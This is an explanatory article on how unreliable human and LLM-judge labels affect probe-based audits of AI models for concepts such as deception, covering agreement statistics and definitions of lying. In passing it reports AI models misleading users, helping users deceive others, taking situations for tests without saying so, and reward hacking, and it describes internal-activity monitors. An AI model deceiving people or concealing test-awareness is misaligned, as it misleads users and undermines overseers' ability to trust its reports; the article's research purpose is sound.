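# Unreliable Human Labels in Concept-Based Audits of AI Models

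## Concept-based audits and where their labels come from

In a concept-based audit, an investigator looks for a named concept, such as deception, flattery or, in an image classifier, stripes, in an AI model's internal computations and not only in its outputs. The usual tools are probes and concept vectors. Researchers build both from examples that each have a concept label, which records whether a person or a machine judged that the example contains the concept. They then check the result against more labeled examples. Labels can be wrong, and careful people often disagree about the right label, but auditors usually treat one set of labels as the truth.

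*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that read a model's internal activity, though its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic uses them partly because a model's written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what the model computes. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the use of a tool that translates internal activity into text in an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. The paper reports that the tool revealed cases in which the model took its situation for a test and did not say so.

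### Activations, probes and concept vectors

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called activations, which may be thousands of entries long. Activations hold rich information about the computation, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that humans cannot interpret them in raw form. They are still usable because a list of *d* numbers marks a point in a space of *d* dimensions. If deceptive examples tend to fall in one region of that space and honest examples in another, a flat boundary between the regions can serve as a detector.

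A linear probe is a detector of this sort. To fit one, a researcher runs labelled examples through the model without changing it, records the activations at a chosen layer and token, and finds a weight for each of the *d* activations. An example's score is the weighted sum of its activations, usually plus a constant. Logistic regression, a common way to find the weights, converts each score into a probability and adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible.

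A concept vector is a direction in the same space that researchers take to represent the concept. The simplest recipe needs no search for weights at all. The researcher averages the activations of all examples with a positive label, averages those of all examples with a negative label, and subtracts:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Suppose each example had only two activations, and that these averaged (3, 1) for the deceptive examples and (1, 1) for the honest ones. The concept vector is the difference, (2, 0). A new transcript with activations (4, 5) scores 2 × 4 + 0 × 5 = 8, and one with activations (1, 5) scores 2. With a threshold between those scores, the vector can also serve as a probe.

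Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared this difference of means with logistic regression on true and false statements, using Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They preferred the simpler difference of means for a theoretical reason. If the directions for truth and some unrelated feature are not at right angles, logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the interference from that feature. The tilt helps to sort the examples, but the resulting direction no longer points along truth. In their experiments, the difference of means generalised to new kinds of statement about as well as other probes did, and it picked out directions with more causal influence on the model's answers. To sort new examples from the same source, they restored the tilt by multiplying by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, which turns the method into linear discriminant analysis.

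*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) fitted linear probes to separate deceptive from non-deceptive arguments generated by models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models but reached 70 to 80 percent accuracy on models above 7 billion parameters, and over 90 percent on the versions of those larger models with extra training in reasoning. Depending on the model, the study found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions that carried information about deception, so it is risky to speak of a single deception vector.

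### TCAV and concept bottleneck models

A probe that detects a concept doesn't show whether the model uses it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a test for this called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). To test whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, for example, the analyst gathers photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, then fits a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The concept vector *v* is the direction perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary. For each zebra photograph, the analyst then computes the directional derivative S = ∇h · v, which measures how the image classifier's zebra score *h* would respond to a small change in the activations along *v*. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

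TCAV needs few example images. In one test, 30 pictures per concept from an image search were enough to show that arms influenced a classifier's dumbbell predictions. TCAV can also expose a model's faults. A model for grading diabetic eye disease often rated mild cases as moderate, and TCAV showed that its "mild" predictions were sensitive to a sign that doctors associate with the moderate grade.

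Since even a random set of pictures produces a vector, Kim and colleagues refit it many times, typically 500, against different random photographs, and discard any concept whose scores do not differ consistently from 0.5. This removes concepts with no stable bearing on the model's decision, but it does not catch a flaw that the positive examples share, because that flaw is present in every run. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, point out that a concept vector gets its name from the label on its example set, so a vector named "striped" may encode both stripes and the colour red. In their study of a skin cancer classifier, changing the negative examples alone substantially changed what a vector meant. *Navigating Neural Space* (first version 2022) showed that the fitting method also matters, because vectors from support vector machines, a widely used type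 of classifier, can give arbitrary TCAV scores.

Concept bottleneck models build the concepts in from the start. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks in two stages, with one part predicting a list of concepts from the input and another predicting the answer from that list alone. For a knee X-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the answer is a grade of arthritis. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct that entry and see how the grade changes. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which supplies synthetic benchmarks for concept bottleneck models, treats such corrections as one of the models' main practical benefits. Correction works only if the model's "bone spur" entry matches what the radiologist means by a bone spur. Koh and colleagues estimate how well the two match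 by comparing predicted concepts with labels on examples held back from training.

### Fitting and scoring

Researchers use labels twice in an audit, first to fit the probe and then to score it. In fitting, the labels determine which activations go into which average. In scoring, they determine which of the probe's outputs count as correct. Good practice is to use separate examples for the two steps. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), for instance, fits each probe to 1,600 sentences from a fitting dataset, tests it on sentences from an evaluation dataset, and repeats the procedure 100 times with different random samples. Testing on separate examples guards against a probe that has merely memorised the ones it was fitted to. But if the same labelling mistake runs through both datasets, the probe can learn the mistake in fitting and be marked correct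 for repeating it in scoring.

Some recent work tries to build detectors without labelled data. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose individual neurons by inspecting the text that activates them, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled data. Scoring these methods still requires labels for which texts are harmful.

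The labels themselves come from three kinds of source:

- People read or look at each example and record a judgement.
- An LLM judge, which is a language model with a prompt that describes the concept, does the same at far greater speed.
- The way a researcher built the example settles the label in advance, as when a scenario instructs a model to lie.

Human labels vary in quality, even within one study. In the X-ray data that Koh and colleagues used, two expert readers graded each knee for arthritis, and a third settled some disagreements. Only one reader assessed most of the individual concepts, such as bone spurs. Nobody recorded those concepts for patients who never reached the threshold for arthritis, and the study marked them as absent. Each label for the study's bird photographs came from a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds, and some workers called a belly red where others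 called it rufous, a reddish brown. The researchers replaced these labels with the majority vote for each species, so if most crows in the data were labeled as having black wings, every crow was. This removed much of the noise but mislabeled some birds whose sex or age gives them different plumage. The models' concept predictions differed from the resulting labels only about 3 percent of the time. This figure measures agreement with the labels, so it equals the models' error about the birds themselves only if the labels are right.

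LLM judges are now common in audits of language models, and the checks on them can be limited. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53 personality traits in two open-weight models and uses one of them, gpt-oss-20b, as the judge. To check the judge, the study compared it with GPT-4.1-mini on three traits, using text from a third model to rule out self-grading. The two judges produced similar curves. An earlier team had compared GPT-4.1-mini with human raters, but this study offers no such comparison for gpt-oss-20b on at least 50 of the 53 traits.

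*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) relies on an LLM judge both to extract its concept vectors and to evaluate them, so a single labeller stands at both points of entry. Human raters did check this judge, on pairs of outputs to which it had given very different scores, one below 20 and the other above 70. Those are the easy cases, and agreement on them reveals little about the outputs in between. On a finer task, sorting text by four motives for evil, the judge's average F1 score against human labels was 0.82. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a labeller finds most of the cases and adds few false ones.)

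Labels by construction need no judge, because each example is written to have or lack the concept. They suit clearly defined concepts. Marks and Tegmark filled in templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and used only simple, uncontroversial statements. Goodfire's *Models know when they’reward hacking* (2026) describes a direction for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by a shortcut without doing the intended task. The company, which sells interpretability tools, found the direction by taking a difference of means on simple synthetic code examples. It presents probes as an alternative to LLM judges, which it calls too slow and expensive for monitoring at scale, and it cites an Anthropic investigation that involved 481 million transcripts, far more than any team of people could label.

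### The measures, and a running example

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 transcripts of a model, and the model is deceptive in 20 of them. The prevalence of deception, meaning the share of transcripts that truly contain it, is 2 percent. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a detector that never flags anything would be right about 980 transcripts, or 98 percent.

Sensitivity, usually called recall in machine learning, is the share of truly deceptive transcripts that a detector flags. Specificity is the share of honest transcripts that it does not flag, and one minus specificity is the false positive rate. Both depend on the threshold the auditor sets, since a lower threshold catches more deception but causes more false alarms.

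AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random deceptive transcript higher than a random honest one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. If there are 20 deceptive and 980 honest transcripts, they form 19,600 deceptive-honest pairs, and an AUROC of 0.95 means that the detector ranks 18,620 of them correctly. A monitor in use must run at one threshold, usually one that produces few false alarms, so auditors also report recall at a fixed false positive rate. At a rate of 1 percent, for example, they set the threshold so that about 10 of the 980 honest transcripts trigger an alarm, then count how many of the 20 deceptive ones do.

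All of this assumes that the auditor knows which 20 transcripts are deceptive. In practice, the auditor relies on a person or an LLM judge to label them, and that labeller has its own sensitivity and specificity. If its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.95, it flags 18 of the 20 deceptive transcripts, but also 49 (5 percent) of the 980 honest ones.

| | Flagged by the labeller | Not flagged | Total |
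|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Honest | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The auditor sees only the bottom row, which has 67 transcripts labelled "deceptive" and 933 labelled "honest". The labels don't distinguish the 18 transcripts among the 67 that are deceptive from the 49 that are honest. If a probe flags 40 of the 67, the audit will record a recall of about 60 percent, but the auditor can't tell from that figure whether the 40 include all 18 of the deceptive transcripts that the labeller caught or none of them.

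## Why annotators disagree and what agreement statistics show

An auditor who doubts the 67 "deceptive" labels in the running example can ask a second person to label the same 1,000 transcripts. The two sets of labels will differ in places, and how the auditor should respond depends on why.

### Slips, open definitions and different concepts

Suppose a customer asks a sales chatbot whether a used car has any faults. The chatbot mentions a worn tyre but leaves out a cracked engine block that appears in its instructions. One labeller marks the transcript as deceptive and the other marks it as honest. The second labeller may have missed the line about the engine. This is a slip, because both labellers accept a definition of deception that settles the case, and one of them misapplied it. Alternatively, the definition may say that deception means "causing a false belief" and never mention omissions,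 so it does not settle the case and both labels are reasonable. Or the labellers may hold different concepts of deception. If one thinks it requires an intention to mislead and the other thinks a misleading result is enough, they will disagree wherever the intention is in doubt, however carefully they read.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, make nearly the same division for judgements of whether an AI's output is safe, using the categories operational failure, policy ambiguity and value pluralism. In their account, operational failures call for better training and quality control, ambiguity for a clearer policy, and pluralism for deliberation about how to include several points of view. A majority vote, the usual way to settle disagreements, treats all three the same way.

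The study found examples of each in DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations with safety ratings from 123 people. For each rater, the researchers fitted a short set of rules that predicts the person's labels from features of the conversation, such as whether the model changes the subject. They then looked for rules that were absent from the same kind of model fitted to safety experts' labels. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user wrote something harmful, although the task was to rate only the model's reply. Others objected when the model deflected a harmful remark without challenging it, and the instructions were unclear about whether deflection was enough. Groups of raters also differed. In one conversation, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the model answers kindly and changes the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while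 older raters more often accepted it.

The two divisions do not match exactly. An annotator who misunderstands the task and rates the whole conversation commits an operational failure, but will repeat it in every conversation, unlike one who skims past a line. People with the same values can also have different concepts. Two people who condemn deception equally, for example, may still disagree about whether an omission is deceptive. Oesterling and colleagues accept that there is no sharp line between ambiguity and pluralism, because whoever clarifies a policy has to choose whose reading prevails. Their example is a rule that outputs should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", which cannot be made more precise without favouring somebody's view of what those words require.

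In a 2022 paper, Barbara Plank used the term "human label variation" for differences of this kind that are not errors. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty had argued in 2015 that the idea of one correct label for every example is a myth, and that disagreement carries information about the example. Auditors can use that information, but they also have to report how often a detector is right, and they can't define "right" without first saying which concept the detector is supposed to find.

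### Telling the causes apart

The auditor can separate the causes of disagreement by changing one thing at a time. The simplest change is to have a labeller label the same transcripts again, once enough time has passed to forget the first answers. The auditor can also add a rule that covers the disputed cases and have both labellers label new transcripts, or bring the labellers together and ask for their reasons.

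| Cause | The same person relabels | The auditor clarifies the definition | The labellers discuss the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The label often changes | Little effect | One labeller concedes quickly |
| Open definition | The label may change on borderline cases | Disagreement shrinks | Both see that the definition does not settle the case |
| Different concepts | The label stays the same | Disagreement shrinks only if both set their own concept aside | Both repeat their reasons and neither moves |

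Relabelling should come before discussion, because people who have discussed a transcript can no longer relabel it independently. Discussion is also the easiest test to misread, since labellers may give way because a colleague is senior or it is late in the day. The auditor should therefore keep the labels from before the meeting.

*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed work on language data and found that few studies report even the simplest of these tests, which is whether labellers agree with themselves. In the paper's own experiments on four tasks, people gave inconsistent answers about 25 percent of the time. When labels are that unstable, two people can disagree often even if they hold the same opinion. A careful reader may also label a borderline example differently on different days without making a mistake, and only a clearer definition will show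 which changes were of this sort. Relabelling doesn't detect raters who have misunderstood the task, since they can be consistently wrong, but a short conversation usually reveals the misunderstanding.

### Biopsies and schizophrenia

Much of the best evidence on expert disagreement comes from medicine. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) had 115 practising pathologists from eight US states diagnose breast biopsies. Each pathologist read 60 of the 240 cases, with one slide per case. The researchers grouped the diagnoses as benign, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (a preinvasive disease of the milk ducts), and invasive cancer. Three internationally recognised specialists set the reference diagnoses by reading every slide separately, then settling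 their differences in four day-long meetings.

The pathologists matched the panel on 96 percent of readings of invasive cancer and 84 percent for DCIS, but only 48 percent for atypia. Their overall agreement of 75.3 percent does not represent ordinary practice, because the study deliberately included more atypia and DCIS than clinics see. Pathologists who read fewer breast cases each week agreed with the panel less often, which suggests that differences in skill caused some of the disagreement. Skill can't explain all of it, since the panel members' first readings of the atypia cases matched their final verdict only 80 percent of the time. Elmore and colleagues point out that tissue varies continuously from benign to malignant and that pathologists impose the boundaries. The study also gave participants no standard definitions and asked them to diagnose as they would at work, so its figures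 don't show whether pathologists who disagreed with the panel had misapplied a definition or used a different one.

Relabelling helps distinguish borderline cases from firm differences of opinion. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier research in which pathologists reread their own cases months later. They repeated their first diagnosis for 92 percent of invasive cancers, 84 percent of DCIS and 53 percent of atypia. The comparison is rough, but on atypia they agreed with themselves hardly more often than Elmore's participants agreed with the panel. Most disagreement about atypia therefore seems to come from borderline cases, and firm differences of opinion between pathologists may add little. Discussion does not always settle such cases. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* describes ten biopsies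 on which local groups of pathologists could not agree. Thirteen British and Irish experts then reviewed the slides and held two further meetings about them.

The best-known case of annotators having different concepts comes from psychiatry. Around 1960, hospital admission rates suggested that schizophrenia was about 50 percent more common in the United States than in England and Wales. *Evaluation of Clinical Phenomena in Psychiatry* raises the possibility that the gap was spurious and came from national habits of diagnosis. Around 1970, the US–UK Diagnostic Project tested this by studying hospital patients in New York and London and showing videotaped interviews to psychiatrists in both countries. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the Americans diagnosed schizophrenia far more often, while the British were more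 likely to diagnose mood disorders.

Carelessness would not make psychiatrists' diagnoses differ by country. *The psychiatric interview* notes that the project could reduce the gap to a minimum by giving psychiatrists a standard interview and shared diagnostic criteria. This worked because both groups adopted the same concept of schizophrenia, but it did not show whether that concept was the best one. The project found the difference only because it compared two countries. If an AI audit's labellers all come from one company, or its LLM judges all come from one developer, the auditors could run every test in the table above without discovering that other competent labellers mean something else by "deception".

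### Kappa and alpha

Raw agreement can look impressive for poor reasons. Two people who answer "honest" almost every time will agree on most transcripts even if neither reads them. Cohen's kappa, which compares two labellers, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of examples on which the labellers agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, if each kept their own rate of positive labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is no better than chance, and negative when it is worse than chance.

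Suppose two labellers have the error rates from the running example, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and half of the transcripts they label are deceptive. If their errors are independent given whether a transcript is deceptive, they agree on 82 percent of the deceptive transcripts (0.90² + 0.10²) and 90.5 percent of the honest ones (0.95² + 0.05²), so Pₒ is 0.8625. Each flags 47.5 percent of all transcripts, so Pₑ is 0.475² + 0.525², or about 0.501. Kappa is then 0.361 / 0.499, or 0.72.

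Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can be used with any number of labellers and with missing labels, and on an ordered scale it can give small disagreements less weight than large ones. When two labellers sort every example into categories, alpha is nearly equivalent to Cohen's kappa, though *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes them as fully equivalent. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each labeller's own rate of positive labels, while alpha pools the rates, so the two diverge when one labeller says "deceptive" much more often than the other. For the labellers above, whose rates are equal, both are 0.72.

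*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* used kappa to measure how well clinicians agreed on diagnoses from the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, using the same criteria and without knowing each other's conclusions. Kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.46 for schizophrenia and 0.28 for major depression (95 percent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35). It also varied by hospital. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 at the University of Texas at San Antonio, although roughly a quarter of the patients at each had the diagnosis. A kappa therefore describes agreement between particular labellers on particular cases, and a team that borrows a published definition can't assume it will get the published agreement.

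Some of the disagreement may not have been error. David Kupfer, who led the task force, told Psychiatric News (2012) that symptoms of depression and anxiety can fluctuate over several weeks, so two clinicians who disagreed could each have been right on the day they saw the patient. The transcripts in an AI audit do not change between readings, so disagreement between annotators cannot be explained this way.

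Boberg and colleagues studied psychiatric diagnosis using written cases, so doctors judging the same case had the same information. They recruited 1,038 doctors in 19 countries, and each diagnosed one or two of nine cases from a list of 30 disorders. Alpha was 0.48, and two doctors who read the same case gave the same diagnosis about 55 percent of the time. Neither seniority nor years of experience made a detectable difference. Almost everyone recognised the case of bipolar disorder, but doctors disagreed about the schizophrenia cases, apparently because many fixed on a prominent feature, such as obsessions, and gave too little weight to signs of psychosis. Under the World Health Organization's manual, ICD-10, the disorder that ranks higher in its hierarchy takes precedence in such cases. Many doctors seem not to have applied this rule, though the study had not told them to work through the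 criteria. They departed from a shared definition, as in a slip, but in a consistent direction.

Whether such figures count as good depends on convention. Krippendorff treats an alpha below 0.67 as poor, and Boberg and colleagues note that psychiatrists in the 1970s wanted a kappa above 0.7. The DSM-5 trials rated a kappa from 0.40 to 0.59 as good. Schizophrenia's kappa of 0.46 fell in that range, and *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial on the results, described the old discrepancies over the diagnosis as largely resolved.

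### When the concept is rare

In the running example, only 20 of the 1,000 transcripts are deceptive. If the same two labellers label them, their labels should be distributed as follows, rounded to whole transcripts.

| | Second labeller: deceptive | Second labeller: honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labeller: deceptive | 19 | 48 | 67 |
| First labeller: honest | 48 | 885 | 933 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

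They agree on 90.3 percent of transcripts, more than when half were deceptive. But they would now agree on 87.5 percent by chance (0.067² + 0.933²), so kappa has dropped from 0.72 to 0.23 (0.028 / 0.125), even though the labellers are as good as before.

For two labellers with equal sensitivity and specificity and independent errors, the formula reduces to

κ = (sensitivity + specificity − 1)² × π(1 − π) / [q(1 − q)]

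where π is the prevalence and q is the share of examples that each labeller flags. The squared term depends only on skill, and here it is 0.85², or 0.72. The rest depends on prevalence. As deception becomes rarer, π(1 − π) shrinks towards zero, but false alarms on honest transcripts keep q(1 − q) from shrinking as far. At a prevalence of 10 percent, kappa is already down to 0.56.

Good labellers can therefore produce a low kappa, but it still reflects a real problem with the labels. Labels that would work well in a balanced set are poor at picking out rare cases. Here, the second labeller confirms only 19 of the first one's 67 flags, and 49 of those 67 transcripts are honest, as the earlier table showed. To bring kappa back to about 0.70, both labellers would need a specificity of 0.995, or about five false alarms each among the 980 honest transcripts, instead of the current 49.

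Some researchers use Gwet's AC1, which, as James explains, calculates chance agreement in a way that is more stable when one label dominates. AC1 is 0.73 when half the transcripts are deceptive and 0.89 in the running example, where deception is rarer. Yet the share of one labeller's flags that the other confirms falls from 86 percent to 28 percent, so an auditor who wants to know about the rare cases should not take reassurance from the higher AC1. The safest course is to publish the four counts in the table, from which a reader can calculate any of these statistics.

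Published AI evaluations have the same problem. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), human raters looked for chatbot replies that refer explicitly to a relationship with the user. They agreed 95.57 percent of the time, yet alpha was 0.101. These figures imply that raters marked the behaviour in only about 2.5 percent of their judgements, close to the rate of deception in the running example. The extreme case is in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), where two raters scored 11 benchmarks on whether they test a certain kind of verification, and both gave all 11 a zero. Chance agreement was therefore also perfect, which makes kappa undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

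The agreement figures in *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) are harder to interpret. Ahmed and colleagues used LLM judges to check whether AI models follow their developers' published rules. To test the judges, they hired three people through Prolific, a recruitment platform, to label 60 responses as compliant or not with rules from OpenAI. The kappas for the three pairs of annotators were 0.226, 0.014 and −0.023. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low kappas to prevalence, since most responses were compliant, but they do not report the raw agreement needed to check this.

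Their other results make the explanation doubtful. When GPT-4.1 judged its own responses against OpenAI's rules, it found about 24 percent non-compliant. If the 60 responses had a similar share of violations, two people as accurate as the labellers in the running example would have a kappa close to 0.7. Either the sample had far fewer violations, or the raters were much less accurate than those labellers, or they understood the rules differently. Ahmed and colleagues also report that the LLM judges agreed with each person at least as well as the other people did. Their figures support this, but the judges' average kappas with each person were only 0.249, 0.173 and 0.001, so a judge could meet that standard and still be a poor guide to compliance.

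*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three LLM judges check 5,000 responses against OpenAI's rules. They flagged 48.1, 36.5 and 35.5 percent of the responses, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.42. Flagged responses were common, so rarity does not explain the disagreement. The researchers traced most of it to different readings of the rules, and less to oversight or error. The judges disagreed, for example, about whether a response that deliberately leaves out some information breaks a rule about being factual. More careful judges would not have settled this, because the rule left the case open.

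### Agreement without accuracy

Labellers can also agree because they make the same mistake. In one SpecEval example, a user writes that a friend is unconscious beside a swimming pool, an ambulance is on its way, and nobody else there knows CPR. Three models gave instructions, and every judge marked every response as a violation of OpenAI's rule on preventing imminent harm. Under that rule, a model should try to prevent harm, but also stick to generic advice and admit its lack of expertise. Ahmed and colleagues think the judges followed the narrow wording and missed the purpose. The judges' reading is defensible, but their unanimity is no evidence for it, because the judges are language models, and models trained in similar ways may well share a habit of literal interpretation.

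Human experts do this too, and in larger numbers. In one of Boberg's cases, written to meet the criteria for schizophrenia, 41 percent of doctors chose obsessive–compulsive disorder and 37 percent chose schizophrenia. A vote would have produced the wrong diagnosis by the study's own standard, although Boberg and colleagues call their reference diagnoses points of comparison, not a definitive truth. Elmore and colleagues identified 17 biopsies on which the specialists at first disagreed and then reached a verdict that differed from the participants' most common diagnosis. Neither the number of participants nor the specialists' reputation proves which group was right.

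Procedures that raise agreement do not guarantee accuracy either. Psychiatrists developed structured interviews, with set questions, to make their diagnoses more consistent. *Does method matter?* compared diagnoses from one such interview with "best-estimate" diagnoses from a fuller assessment over several meetings, in 55 patients on their first hospital admission. Kappa between the two methods was 0.21. This shows that a standard procedure can lead clinicians to a different conclusion from the one they would reach with more information, though it does not show which method was wrong. Similarly, if a labelling guide for deception covered only outright false statements, labellers would agree more, but the audit would miss every misleading omission.

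The usual reply is that agreement is still necessary for validity, even if it isn't sufficient. The report on the DSM-5 trials argues that a diagnosis cannot be valid if clinicians can't agree on who has the disorder, because the patients who receive it are then unlikely to share a cause or respond to the same treatment. It accepts that a measurement can be reliable without being valid. For example, clinicians can measure a fever consistently without learning which disease caused it.

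The reply is sound for individual labels. In the running example, the two labellers disagree on about 97 transcripts. If every transcript has one true label, exactly one labeller is wrong in each disagreement, so together they made at least 97 errors, or about 48 each on average. That minimum is close to the true figure of 51 each. But agreement doesn't limit how many errors they could have made. If the second labeller had copied the first, they would have disagreed on nothing and still made 51 errors each. The minimum also assumes a shared concept, because two people who mean different things by "deception" can disagree without either making an error.

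The reply is weaker for labels that combine several people's judgements. Suppose three labellers with the same error rates read every transcript and the auditor takes the majority vote. If their errors are independent, the vote catches about 19 of the 20 deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags only about seven honest ones. Any two of these labellers have a kappa of 0.23, but two separate panels of three would have a kappa of about 0.71. Individuals can therefore agree poorly and still produce good labels by voting. This result depends on the errors being independent, as do the results of many statistical models that estimate labellers' errors from their pattern of agreement. If all three labellers overlook omissions, the vote will miss them too, and a second panel with the same blind spot will agree with the first. An auditor who relies on a vote should therefore measure agreement between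 whole panels, recruit those panels from different places, and test them on transcripts where deception is as rare as it is in the audit.

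## What counts as deception

Some labellers disagree because they hold different concepts of deception. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have proposed several. All of these concepts count a model's self-serving lie to its user as deception, but they differ on jokes, fiction and selective reporting, which are common in language model transcripts.

### Five definitions

The simplest candidate definition of deception is making a false statement. Labellers can check whether a statement is false without knowing anything about the speaker, but every honest mistake would then count as deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the example of George, who tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. If George believes it, he is not lying, even if the enemy has none.

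A believed-false statement is one that the speaker thinks is false, whether or not it is. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade happens to be in the cemetery, so the statement is true but believed false. Liars' Bench, a benchmark for AI lie detectors, uses a definition of this kind, under which a model lies when it contradicts what it consistently says without pressure to lie. A lie-detection competition adopted the same definition, which EleutherAI, an AI research group, discusses in an August 2026 retrospective on the competition.

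Under the traditional definition, to lie is to tell another person something one believes is false, intending that person to believe it. The lie need not succeed, but the speaker must believe the addressee is a person. The encyclopedia lists robots, goldfish and dogs among the things one cannot lie to. Read strictly, the definition does not count an AI agent as lying when it knowingly misinforms another AI agent. *Lying and Deception* notes that some philosophers deny that a liar must intend to deceive. Their usual examples are bald-faced lies, which people tell to listeners who already know the truth.

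Misleading here means leaving an audience with a false belief by any means, including true statements and silence. In a well-known example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that he has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. He has, but she also went on a date with him the night before. Some philosophers would call Mary's answer a lie, but the traditional definition does not, and neither does the philosopher Joseph Ellin. According to *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, he reserves "lie" for statements the speaker believes are false and counts misleading truths and deliberate withholding as deception, which he thinks can also be inadvertent. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) borrows a finer division from communication research, in which a speaker can leave out a fact, distort it, change the subject or blur the meaning. Only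 distortion requires a false statement.

Strategic deception means misleading someone in pursuit of a goal. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) defines a deceptive response as one that systematically misleads in service of an objective other than giving the user truthful information. Its labelling rubric requires a judge to identify who would be misled, what false belief that person would form, and what evidence shows that the deception was deliberate. This definition excludes mistakes and comes closest to what AI safety researchers worry about, but a transcript may contain little evidence of a goal.

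### Five hard cases

The table applies each definition to the same five cases. In the first three, the audience understands what the speaker is doing.

| Case | False statement | Believed-false statement | Traditional lie | Misleading | Strategic deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm: "Great weather today", said in heavy rain | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Role-played lie: a model writes the part of a spy who lies to a guard | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
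| Announced falsehood: a model warns that its next answer will be false, then gives it | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| True but misleading report: a sales chatbot mentions a worn tyre and omits a cracked engine block | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the omission serves a goal |
| Learned reflex: a model answers falsely whenever a message contains a cue from its training | Yes | Depends on how one measures belief | Doubtful, for lack of a clear intention | Yes | No |

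Each of the first four cases counts as deception under either "believed-false statement" or "misleading", but not both. An auditor who switches from one definition to the other changes which transcripts are positive, as well as how many.

Whether a sarcastic remark counts as a lie can depend on the speaker's aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Yin, who has no girlfriend but wants people to think he does. His friend Bolin already suspects that Yin is secretly dating someone. When Bolin asks, Yin answers ironically, "Yeah, right, I have a girlfriend", hoping Bolin will think he is using irony to hide a real relationship. The traditional definition counts this as a lie. A labeller who saw only the sentence could not tell it from an ordinary joke.

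Role-play makes it unclear whose beliefs matter. In one of the scenarios that Cai and colleagues labelled, the user tells a model that it is a celebrity's publicist and asks for a tweet with an invented health excuse, which the model writes. The user knows that the excuse is false, but the celebrity's followers would not, and the annotators labelled the response deceptive. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses software engineering tasks to test separately whether models deceive their users and whether they help users deceive others. Without added rewards or pressure, GPT-5.5 misled its own user about an impossible request in 2.5 percent of responses. When a user asked for help in misleading somebody else, it helped 44 percent of the time. Whether GPT-5.5 looks honest therefore depends on whether the definition of deception includes helping others to deceive.

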